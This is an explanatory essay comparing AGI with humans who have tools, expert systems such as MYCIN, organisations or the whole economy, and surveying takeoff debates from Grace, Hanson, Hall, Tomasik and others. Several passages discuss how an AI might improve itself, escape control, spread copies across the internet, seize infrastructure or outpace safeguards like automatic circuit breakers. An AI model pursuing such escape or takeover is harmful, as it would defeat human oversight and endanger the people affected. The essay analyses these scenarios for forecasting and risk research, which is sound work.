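# Humans with tools and expert systems as a baseline for judging artificial general intelligence

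## General AI, expert systems and the possible baselines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly any cognitive task at least as well as a skilled person. There is no agreed test for it, partly because "a skilled person" can mean someone working from memory or the same person with a laptop, a search engine and specialist software. How far ahead of people an AGI would be depends largely on which baseline is used. Katja Grace (2022) gives the example of art in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on the argument that AI threatens human survival. By late 2022, artists could use AI programs that produce a picture very quickly, so an AI that made art by itself would be much faster than a human of 2015 but, she writes, "perhaps hardly faster than a human of late 2022".

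The example depends on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool does a piece of work when a person asks for it, and the person decides the goal, what to request and what to do with the result. An agent takes the goal and works out the steps itself. In Grace's account, the two may do almost the same cognitive labour, but the agent also automates the high-level strategy. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades the difference in six levels. At the lowest, a person does everything. With "AI as a Tool", the person controls the whole task and hands over the dull parts. With "AI as a Consultant", the machine has a substantial role, but only when someone invokes it. Two more levels come before "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous. A very capable system can still be low on this scale if its designers or users prefer that.

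Much of the interest in the comparison comes from forecasts of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Writers call a takeoff "hard" if it is fast and local, with one project getting far ahead of everyone else, and "soft" if it is gradual and spread through society. Grace argues that if people with tools stay close behind the best agents, any loss of human control would be slower and easier to prevent. She does not claim that people would stay ahead, and she allows that the gap might still be overwhelming.

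### How an expert system works

People were working with expert systems long before the art programs. An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, typically if-then rules taken from experts, to problems in one field. The classic example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the 1984 book by MYCIN's makers, describes the design. A knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and a separate inference engine links the rules together to reach a conclusion. This separation let the makers correct the medical knowledge without rewriting the inference engine.

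A simplified pair of rules in MYCIN's style shows the engine at work:

- Rule 1: If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and grows only without oxygen, then there is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*.
- Rule 2: If there is evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*, and the patient has no allergy to drug D, then there is evidence that D is a suitable treatment.

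The engine starts from the goal, a suitable treatment, and looks for a rule that ends in one. It finds Rule 2, but the rule's first condition is still unknown, so the engine looks for a rule that would establish it and finds Rule 1. No rule in the store leads to the dye result, the shape or the response to oxygen, which are facts about this patient's sample, so the program displays a question about each. The doctor types in the laboratory's early findings: Gram-negative, rod-shaped, no growth in oxygen. Rule 1 now yields evidence of *Bacteroides*. The program then displays a question about allergies, the doctor answers "none", and Rule 2 yields drug D. This is called backward chaining. Forward chaining runs the same rules from the data to whatever follows from them.

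The real program attached numbers to its conclusions to track how strong the evidence was. It also had an explanation subsystem. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could use it to see the reasoning and notice, for example, that one of the typed answers was wrong.

That feature only makes sense in a machine meant to advise someone, and the makers had practical reasons for wanting an adviser. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism for certain, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long, so a doctor has to prescribe on partial clues. Many did it badly. The chapter cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital, 340 of whom received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of expert physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of those treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Specialists in infectious disease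 could have helped, where a hospital had one to call. The Stanford group had first planned a program that would watch prescriptions and flag the bad ones, then saw that such a monitor would itself have to be an expert in choosing drugs, and that feeding it meant linking three separate computers. A consultant that got its facts from a doctor at a keyboard avoided the linking. So MYCIN stood in for the absent specialist while the doctor stayed, examined the patient and signed the prescription. (Whether users of such systems did better than doctors without them is an empirical matter, and researchers later ran trials on it.)

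### Five baselines

MYCIN's patient also serves to set out the possible rivals for an AGI, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. **An unaided person.** A doctor works from memory, with no book, laboratory or computer.
2. **A person with tools.** The same doctor has laboratory reports, reference works, a patient database and a search engine.
3. **An expert with an expert system.** The doctor answers MYCIN's questions and weighs its advice against what the patient looks like. A present-day doctor might consult a language model instead.
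4. **An organisation.** A hospital brings microbiologists, pharmacists, nurses and specialists to the case, along with all their software and the procedures that tell them who does what.
5. **The whole economy.** Hospitals, universities, drug companies and equipment makers together can do something that no single hospital can, such as bring a new antibiotic into use.

An AI might beat the first of these baselines on nearly every case and lose to the fourth on most. The gap between them depends on the task. Grace gives an example where they almost coincide. Suppose no human can solve a mathematics problem of difficulty 10, though several can solve problems of difficulty 9. Then society as a whole cannot solve a 10 either, and the first AI to do so is better than everyone put together but only slightly better than the best mathematician. When many people can share the work, however, an AI could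 be well ahead of any individual and still far behind the organisation.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Whichever baseline is chosen, it must specify when the tools date from. It can be fixed, giving people the tools of a stated year, as "a human of 2015" does, or moving, giving them the best tools available at the time of each comparison. Grace favours a moving baseline, arguing that "human level capability" is itself a moving target.

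The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose an illustrator in 2015 needs ten hours for a picture, an illustrator in late 2022 with AI tools needs ten minutes, and a new AI agent needs eight minutes. The agent is 75 times as fast as the fixed 2015 baseline but only 1.25 times as fast as the moving baseline, which includes the newer tools. The larger figure measures how far the technology as a whole has come since 2015. People who want a fixed threshold will prefer it, which is why some AI developers write dates into their safety rules. The smaller figure measures what this agent adds to the tools already available.

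But a moving baseline becomes uninformative if the AI being judged counts among the tools people may use, because people can then never fall far behind it on any task they can simply hand over to it. A counterfactual baseline avoids this problem by comparing the AI with what people would have achieved without it, using everything else available to them. Morris and colleagues reason similarly about self-driving cars. To judge whether such a car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who has none, because the assisted driver is the one the car would replace.

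### What the well-known definitions assume

Few definitions of AGI state a baseline explicitly. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The charter does not mention tools, but people do paid work with their employer's equipment, and an accountant without a spreadsheet is not doing the job at its market value. The natural reading is therefore a person with tools. Since firms rather than individuals produce much of what the economy values, one could also raise the baseline to a whole organisation. OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves the term undefined. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents defined AGI as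 AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, which involves no comparison with human performance.

Google DeepMind's scale, the Levels of AGI, is more exact. Morris and colleagues rank a system by the share of skilled adults it matches on most cognitive tasks. The threshold is the 50th percentile for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Exceptional" (called "Virtuoso" before the September 2025 version). "Skilled" means that only people who have the skill count, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The top level, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. Because percentiles rank people individually, a system could outperform every person alive and still do worse than a well-run laboratory. Organised people do appear in the scale at level 0, where the example of a general system without AI is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service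 that distributes small jobs to workers online. Morris and colleagues call it an open question whether the people in a human benchmark should have tools, and suspect that the answer varies by task.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and placing each system within the range of human scores. The human sample is a cross-section of adults who have finished secondary school, which is a lower bar than skilled practitioners. Both sides get the same instructions and the same access to external tools. Burnell and colleagues require this because they want to test the AI together with its built-in tools, which testers often cannot separate from the underlying model. They concede that crediting the AI with what its tools can do is awkward,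 like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Equal access removes the unfairness of giving tools to only one side, but it does not make the sample a strong baseline, because a secondary-school graduate with the AI's search engine is still less capable than a specialist with specialist software.

The phrase "unaided machines" in the best-known survey of AI researchers causes a different confusion. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, in the third of four rounds according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The word "unaided" applies to the machines, which must manage without human help. The workers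 presumably have their usual computers, but each respondent had to decide whether to assume this.

Small changes in wording had large effects in that survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Other respondents were asked a nearly equivalent question, about machines that could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The forecasts are three years old, but the 69-year gap matters more here than the dates. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap but suspect a framing effect. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a person with colleagues and equipment, while "task" makes them think of somebody alone with a problem, but the survey did not test this.

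Keep the Future Human, an online essay on AI policy, sets the highest bar of the group. Its "full" AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, which no single human does. The essay compares this to the intelligence of "large collections of top human experts" and reserves the term superintelligence for systems that outperform collective human expertise. A system could therefore count as AGI under one of these writers' definitions but lack the expertise in several professions that another's requires.

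### Three forms of superintelligence

Saying that an AI is far better than people also doesn't specify how it is better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves as it gains members or organises them better. Bostrom reserves this second term for a system that vastly outstrips any existing one across many general fields, so today's companies and universities do not qualify, though they are the same sort of thing on a smaller scale. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans can do things that other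 animals cannot. The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is directly suited to, but he considers their indirect reach the same because any of them could eventually build the other two.

Each of the three forms challenges a different baseline. People with computers already have a modest version of collective intelligence, so an AI that consists of many cooperating copies competes with organisations at something they already do. Speed is harder for an organisation to match. In Grace's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups need tasks that can be split into parallel parts, and they lose time communicating. She infers that a fast enough single mind could do whatever a comparable group can. The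 best objection she finds is that groups contain varied knowledge and approaches, and she replies that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. Her reply seems right for methods that the system already has or can learn from written sources, but weaker where the variety comes from people having lived and worked in different places.

Quality is the form that would most clearly exceed every baseline on the list, because adding people or hours to a baseline would not help.

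### What a fair comparison holds equal

Even if a comparison specifies the rival, the date of its tools and the kind of superiority, the result can still mislead if the two sides work under different conditions. Four conditions matter most.

Time is the easiest part of a baseline to overlook. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. If the baseline sets no deadline, a fast AI gets no credit for its speed. A very short deadline excludes organisations, because their planning is slow and done in advance. Grace gives the example of a shop chain faced with someone stealing chewing gum. The employee at the door reacts as quickly as any individual would, and any intelligence the company contributes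 went into its procedures months or years earlier.

Comparisons should also account for cost. The AI Impacts survey includes it in its definition with the phrase "more cheaply", while a percentile on a test leaves it out. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems give very different results when they repeat the same task. If a developer runs a system a hundred times and keeps the best answer, the fair comparison is with a team that could be hired for the cost of all hundred runs.

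It is hard to give people and an AI the same information. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test meant to measure memory. If the AI can search the internet, the test measures searching instead. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison even, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Some knowledge is also not written down. Grace observes that people pick it up from colleagues and by copying habits, and that a factory embodies its builders' know-how, which even its owner may be unable to write out. An AI that has read everything published may lack this knowledge unless somebody gives it the same chance to learn on the job.

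Permission to act also matters. What a person can accomplish today depends heavily on whether other people employ them, pay them and listen to them. Grace expects the same to hold for AI systems, which humans may choose to give few such opportunities. Morris and colleagues and the AI Impacts survey both deliberately set this aside and focus on what a system could do rather than what people have let it do. That is reasonable for measuring ability if both sides are assumed to have the same permissions, but a forecast of what will happen has to use the real ones. Doctors could order blood tests but MYCIN could not, so a comparison that ignored this difference would partly have measured the hospital's rules.

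## The view that organisations with computers are the proper rival

Teams nearly always design microprocessors, drugs and bridges, using computers and what earlier teams published. An AI that outperforms every individual expert may therefore still not outperform the teams that do this work. This is the basic argument for comparing AI with organisations or the whole economy. Its proponents add that such collectives already do much of what others expect from a superintelligence.

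### Intel as a self-improving intelligence

In a 2010 essay, Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science fiction writer, argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist. He describes these as groups of people who collaborate, often electronically, with the support of software and vast online stores of knowledge, and who do science that no unaided individual could do. Naam was responding to the familiar prediction that a greater-than-human intelligence will advance science faster than people can, then use its abilities to improve itself, faster with each cycle. The philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes the essay at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*.

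Organisations with computers also improve themselves. At Intel, large teams of people and computers design the next generation of microprocessors. Faster chips let the engineers run more sophisticated simulations and let the design software take over more of their work, so each generation directly helps Intel design the next. Yet Intel never grew explosively, and its percentage growth slowed as it got bigger. Naam writes that Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers slowed in the same way. In markets as in nature, negative feedback tends to counteract even powerful positive feedback.

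Company growth is an odd measure, because Intel's sales could level off as it ran out of customers even while its chips kept improving at a steady rate, as they did for decades. The example is better evidence that a strong feedback loop can run for a long time without running away. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the loop lost its slowest parts. Intel's engineers did not speed up along with its computers, and a new chip took years to design, manufacture and put to work on the next design. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, treats this delay, the "generation time" of a loop, as pivotal. The paper finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so progress could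 be much faster than Intel's without being a literal explosion.

Some people deny that a company is an intelligence in the relevant sense. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the objections of Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk. He uses "superhuman" to mean at least as good as humans at just about every skill, and companies are not usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. Companies also consist of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post answers that skills irrelevant to an organisation's goals shouldn't count against it, and that an organisation includes its computers, which may well fill warehouses.

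The first answer gives up the generality that defines AGI. A defender of the collective baseline would do better to use the whole economy instead of the company, because the economy includes composers and mathematicians. The second answer is right about calculation, but for most of Intel's history a person still had to judge what the computers' results meant.

### Whether rising difficulty stops the loop

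Naam returned to the subject in 2014 in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, this time arguing that each improvement in intelligence would be harder than the last. Gwern quotes both posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and then argues against them.

Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. On that assumption, Naam concludes in his first post that an AI twice as intelligent as its entire team could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to get this figure by dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2. But this assumes that the team, with an intelligence of 1, can build only a mind with an intelligence of 1, when in the example it has just built one with an intelligence of 2.

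The second post starts more consistently, from an intelligence of 1 that can create a 2. If *x* is the designer's intelligence and each generation gets the same time and hardware, the next generation's intelligence is 2√*x*. The AI at 2 then designs a successor at 2.83, which is 41% better than itself rather than 30% worse. The following generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without passing it. The correction therefore doesn't change Naam's main conclusion that there is no runaway under almost any assumption in which difficulty rises faster than intelligence.

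Gwern objects that the argument holds resources fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more computers or create more agents. Naam says that his curves leave out the benefit of new hardware over time, but this is a large omission. If each AI has twice the hardware of whoever designed it, and twice the hardware means twice the design work, the series becomes 2, 4, 8, 16 and has no ceiling. The square law is the same in both cases, so the difference depends on whether somebody keeps supplying the hardware.

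The novelist William Hertling, Naam's friendliest critic, accepts that there will be no overnight takeoff and gives a further reason. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014) imagines a first AGI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of tests to check that nothing else got worse. One round of improvements therefore takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, because the AI is too big to run many tests at once.

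Hertling disagrees with Naam about what happens after the first AGI. Naam had pointed out that the first AGI might match a human but not the accumulated intelligence of the many thousands of scientists behind it. Hertling replies that there won't be just one AGI for long. Very strong human chess players number in the hundreds or low thousands, he guesses, while millions of computers can run the best chess program. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AGI that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty, by which time there could be a whole civilisation of AGIs.

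The chess comparison shows how cheaply software can be copied, but running a million copies of a chess program, each playing its own game, doesn't improve the play in any of them. Copies help when there is a lot of separate work to do. The twenty-year wait now looks too long. Training a modern language model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer with enough computers to train one can usually run many copies as soon as training finishes.

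### Engelbart's laboratory as a test case

The economist Robin Hanson approached the question in 2008 by imagining a company. His posts open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of his exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom").

In Hanson's argument, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and types of tool can aid each other in a loop. If the loop is short and its links are strong, all its tools can improve together very fast, but these bursts usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

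Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, believes it has found the right set of tools for another burst. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements for its own tool developers, who will use them to make more. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, and then, in effect, to take over the world. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

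He thinks one real person, Douglas Engelbart, came close to trying it. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly by helping to improve one another. Engelbart called the strategy bootstrapping. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes it as a small team building a rudimentary prototype, using it heavily and developing whatever most increases the team's effectiveness. The developers are the first users, so each improvement should help them make the next.

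Engelbart spent years trying this. According to the Computer History Museum, his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute had 50 people at its peak. Its one big product, the oNLine System (NLS), included linked documents, email, word processing, video conferencing and shared editing. The computer mouse began as an accessory to it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the system for ninety minutes to more than 1,000 computer professionals, most of whom had seen nothing like it.

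The laboratory then declined. Its main patron left the government's research agency in 1969, and its grants began to shrink. Many users found NLS hard to learn and turned to cruder, faster tools. The patron later led a computer laboratory at Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which hired away some of Engelbart's closest colleagues. In 1977 the institute sold what was left of the project.

Engelbart's team had a long head start on the most powerful invention of its century, but it did not displace anybody. Hanson doubts that the team lacked only a few insights, and suspects that even travelling through time to see modern tools demonstrated would have made little difference. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's tools apparently didn't make his team radically more productive even at improving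 those tools. Hanson asks why, if UberTool is implausible, it is reasonable to expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to improve itself and take over the world.

Engelbart's case only partly tests this question. The museum's account gives many ordinary reasons for his failure, including money, management and a difficult product. Engelbart also never followed UberTool's plan of secrecy, since he showed his best work to a thousand rivals and hoped to put it on a public network. His staff's move to Xerox fits Hanson's point that leaks of information keep competitors close together. The museum also reports that some features of NLS are still not widely used, which strongly supports Hanson's point that the big ideas needed decades of other people's work. Yudkowsky's short answer was that human tools improve their makers' abilities too slowly.

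Hanson was still making the argument about small insights in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in performance account for a small share of the total improvement. He expected intelligence, like industry, to need a great many tools, each only partly general. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks far too slow after the progress of the seven years since. That progress came largely from general models that learn many skills from one training process, which counts against his picture of separately built tools. It counts less against his point about communities, because those models learned from text and code that millions of people wrote.

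### One AI against the economy

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall makes a related argument, with numbers, in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay. He asks how a newly built human-level AI should spend its time to become more capable.

He estimates that about 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers, and that about 1% of those, or 30,000 people, work in fields related to cognitive science. If together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, each researcher's share of the improvement is about 0.002% a year. An AI with the ability of one researcher would therefore improve itself at about that rate. It would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

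Even an AI that is good at designing chips should sell its designs and buy software, because it will improve more by specialising and trading than by doing everything itself. Waiting until it is bigger doesn't solve the problem. Once AI labour is cheap, the rest of the industry will use it too, so the size at which the AI would do better alone keeps increasing. Hall's example is that the AI may get better at making chips, but so will Intel. He finds that the conclusion holds even if the AI puts all its resources into improving itself and the field needs only 300 researchers instead of 30,000.

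In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik finds this view one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeoff by one AI. To become a world superpower, the AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people with all their natural resources and equipment. He notes that power-hungry humans mostly go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley rather than plan world domination on their own.

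The argument assumes that the AI contributes about as much as one researcher and that the market sells the best improvements. Hall defends the first assumption by saying that many stories of overnight takeoff are circular, because they give the AI far more than human ability at the start, and he is right that the extra ability needs an explanation. The second assumption does not fully hold if a company keeps its strongest AI for its own research, because that company withholds part of what Hall's accountant was supposed to buy and to that extent behaves like UberTool.

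Vinding writes that strong versions of the self-improvement argument seem to assume that human programmers are by far the main bottleneck in building better machines. Even if they are, he argues, a millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as the production of hardware and energy. The question would then be whether the whole economy can grow explosively, and nearly everyone is already working to make the economy grow.

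*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives rough figures for how one bottleneck replaces another. If AI can do half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which is loosely like doubling the number of researchers. If AI can do 90%, the effect is like having ten times as many researchers. At 100%, research is limited by the cost and supply of the chips that run the AI researchers, rather than by people.

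These points show that a limit exists, but not how far progress can go before reaching it. Ten times as many researchers could make an enormous difference even if chips then held them back, and better software gets more work out of existing chips. Vinding concedes that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly before. He doubts it will do so again because of recent trends in economic and hardware growth, but people still did most of the research during the period those trends cover.

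### Alice, Bob and von Neumann

Introductions to AI risk often start from the claim that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Grace thinks this credits individual minds with a dominance that societies achieved.

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. A great deal of intelligence went into Bob's power, most of it other people's, including Alice's. Bob also benefits from far better coordination through banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice had only an occasional meeting of tribes. On this account, human-level intelligence without a society is worth very little, which Grace describes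 as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

An AGI would start with the internet, not in the Stone Age, so the relevant comparison is between two minds of different ability in the same society. Grace argues that ability makes little difference there too. Present-day geniuses live much like everyone else. Someone twice as clever as any other human gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. For the same reason, she expects a moderately superhuman AI to sell its work, or have its owners sell it, rather than build up a private stock of inventions.

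How people live is a weak test of this, because a mathematician and an accountant shop in the same supermarkets whatever they have contributed. Grace's example of the Manhattan Project is a better test. A hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb, and adding the famously brilliant John von Neumann did not drastically shorten the work. A few individuals, more likely managers than scientists, may have kept it from taking twice the labour. Grace writes that if a hundred thousand people can make a fantastic weapon, expecting an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

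Most of the people counted in that number built and ran plants rather than doing physics. A brilliant mind in a computer would replace few of the construction workers, which helps Grace's case against a lone AI with no factories. But a far smaller group did the project's scientific work, and an AI would need to outperform only that group to lead the science. The size of the group an AI has to rival therefore depends on the part of the job in question. Grace makes a similar allowance for fields where success depends on a few very capable people, and gives the hardest mathematics problems as an example.

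Her largest concession is about the two advantages Bob had over Alice. She guesses that AI systems will easily be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. If she is right, AI may be in an even stronger position if power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation than it was in the simple story, where power came from individual intelligence. Her guess is plausible, and it weakens any attempt to use her argument as a general reassurance.

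### One AI or many copies

The arguments of Hall and Grace depend heavily on there being only one AI, or a few. Hall himself also considers the case of many AIs. In his example, the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do each of their jobs, start 30,000 copies and resign, and their salaries are used to rent the servers. On the first day, the copies do exactly as much research as the people did. But the same salary budget rents more computing each year, and the copies' research also makes their own software more efficient. If software improves as fast as hardware, the 30,000 copies grow in a decade to the equivalent of about 5 billion human researchers.

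That figure depends heavily on the assumed pace of Moore's law. Hall's numbers imply that computing power doubles about every 14 months. With Hertling's 18 months, the same calculation gives roughly 310 million. Hall treats his result as an upper bound, because exponential growth usually levels off and the slowest component, such as memory or communications, holds back the rest. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times the original field. The calculation starts from the same ability per AI that made the lone accountant's research worthless, but the AI workforce gets cheaper every year, unlike human researchers.

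Copying removes Grace's factor of a hundred thousand in the same way, if somebody can afford a hundred thousand copies. Grace acknowledges that her argument leaves room for great progress by a group of AI systems whose combined ability exceeds that of a great many people. *Foom & Doom 1* argues by analogy that groups of AGIs should not need humans to direct them, since groups of humans founded companies and went to the moon without angels directing them. A comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's essay, predicts that copies of an AI would work together far more coherently than any corporation.

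Copies may work together more efficiently than a human team, since they needn't compete for promotion and may share what they know more easily, whereas communication takes up a good part of a human team's time. But 30,000 copies of one researcher are not obviously as useful as 30,000 different researchers. The copies have the same gaps and are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may catch fewer errors when they check one another's work. In the calculation, Hall assumes the two groups are equally useful.

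Copies also need somewhere to run. Tomasik observes that a good way for an AI to spread across the internet would be to become a product that many people want to install, which would put it back in the market that Hall recommended. But he thinks it might then take control of human infrastructure without having improved itself. If the copies pay for what they use, Vinding's limits apply more strongly as they multiply, because each one needs chips and electricity that others also want. Hanson's small insights would be easier to collect if the copies worked in thousands of different businesses, but their customers and competitors would be learning from the same work.

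## The view that people's tools will improve as AI does

An AI that makes money by selling its work also improves its customers' tools. Some writers argue more generally that developers will reach human-level AI through a long series of weaker systems, most of them worth selling, and that people everywhere will already be using those systems when the last one is built. They conclude that an AGI should be compared with a person or organisation whose tools are nearly as good as the AGI itself, which is the main argument for a moving baseline.

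### The world into which a human-level AI would arrive

Tomasik thinks that imagining human-level AI in today's world is like imagining a tyrannosaur in a modern city. He expects AI to overtake people in many narrow fields before it overtakes them in all, and he expects the narrow systems to help people respond to the general one. For example, a program trained on war games could suggest military responses to an AI that had escaped control. He also quotes a forum commenter, HungryHobo, who pointed out that anything a developer could give a near-human AI to help it write software would already be in the toolkits ordinary programmers use.

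People can't react within milliseconds, but they can build automatic responses in advance. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading set off a spiral too fast for anyone to follow, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped it just as fast. This suggests that such safeguards can handle the kinds of accidents people foresee, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop an opponent that knows about them.

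Much of Tomasik's case is a reply to Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* gives several reasons to expect a hard takeoff. One is that an AI might cross a threshold in reading ability and suddenly absorb the whole internet. Tomasik answers that humanity has already read most of the internet, because people wrote it. He also doubts the threshold, arguing that an AI that reads like a six-year-old would come before one that reads like a ten-year-old. The earlier AI's owners would already have fed it the internet, because companies turn even modest improvements into products.

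Tomasik's doubt about the threshold has held up well. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of web text while the models still understood it poorly, and their comprehension improved gradually. His claim about humanity is weaker. Although someone has read nearly every page, each person has read only a tiny fraction of the total, so two related facts may be known only to people who never meet. Search engines help only those who know what to look for. Language models help more, but that supports his argument about tools rather than his claim about humanity's reading.

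Bostrom also allows that a single missing insight could turn a feeble AI into a formidable one. Tomasik finds little precedent for this in the history of technology, apart perhaps from nuclear weapons. He thinks general intelligence can work with parts missing, because people can do the missing part by hand, or programmers can write a narrow program for it, until someone finds a general solution. He therefore expects half-finished AGIs, with people filling the gaps, to upend society many times before anyone finishes one.

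On this account, the last component gives the human–tool combination no new ability, but it could still make the combination much faster. Suppose a job has ten steps. The AI does nine of them in a minute each and a person does the tenth in an hour, so the job takes 69 minutes. If the AI learns to do the tenth step in a minute, the job takes ten minutes, which is nearly seven times as fast.

The usual reason for expecting a sharp break is self-improvement, and Tomasik gives a simplified model of it. Let *I* be the intelligence of AI systems. While people build them, *I* grows at a constant rate that depends on human engineering ability, so d*I*/d*t* = *c* and growth is linear. Once the systems design themselves, the rate is proportional to their own intelligence, so d*I*/d*t* = *kI* and growth is exponential. Tomasik questions what is special about this change, since people can already read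 and change the source code of AI systems, and it is usually easier to improve something less intelligent than oneself than to improve an equal.

The two equations also leave out tools. If engineers use the AI they have built so far, their equation is closer to d*I*/d*t* = *c* + *kI*, and exponential growth starts long before they leave. Removing *c* when they leave then slows growth slightly. Their leaving would speed up growth only if they had been slowing the machines down, for instance by taking a week to approve each experiment.

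Bostrom also argues that one project could outpace a more capable world because most of the world's capability is used for other things. Tomasik replies that Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, took 15 people about four years to build, using tools that millions of others had made, and was a far smaller step than an intelligence able to outpace the world would be. He thinks one of the main disagreements between the two sides is how many people the larger step would need.

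Tomasik's largest concession is about speed. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do the work of 10,000 engineers if the work divided neatly, and it could also copy itself. Tomasik suggests that slightly subhuman AIs working for people might close some of that gap. This assumes that such AIs will exist, which in turn assumes that AI will improve without sudden jumps, as he and the researcher Paul Christiano expect.

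### What an agent has that a person with a tool lacks

Even with tools from the same technology, people might lag behind an agent. Grace identifies three advantages that the agent could have.

For some kinds of work, there may be no equivalent tool, because training a system to do the work well may always produce an agent rather than a system that only waits for requests.

An agent can also work from the overall goal. Suppose an engineer wants a cheaper battery and uses one program to propose materials and another to simulate them. Both may work well, but neither can rule out promising materials that the factory can't handle. An agent given the whole goal could consider the factory's limits from the start.

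Finally, using an ability of one's own mind is smoother than using a tool. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head does it all day, while someone with a calculator has to get it out first. Grace guesses that mental calculation helps people buy cheaper groceries but doesn't help them make large financial choices, because those are worth the short delay of fetching a calculator. Smoothness therefore matters most in brief, fast, unimportant tasks. She is unsure how much the other two advantages matter. If they matter little, agents would excel at quick dealings with people and fast-moving strategic situations, while people with tools would do most advanced science.

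The calculator example involves only one hand-over between person and tool, but a large task may involve thousands. Suppose a research project has 5,000 steps, each depending on the last, and a scientist spends five minutes reading each result and deciding what to request next. Those pauses add up to about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, and an agent doesn't need them. Whether the interface matters seems to depend less on the size of the task than on how often control passes between person and tool.

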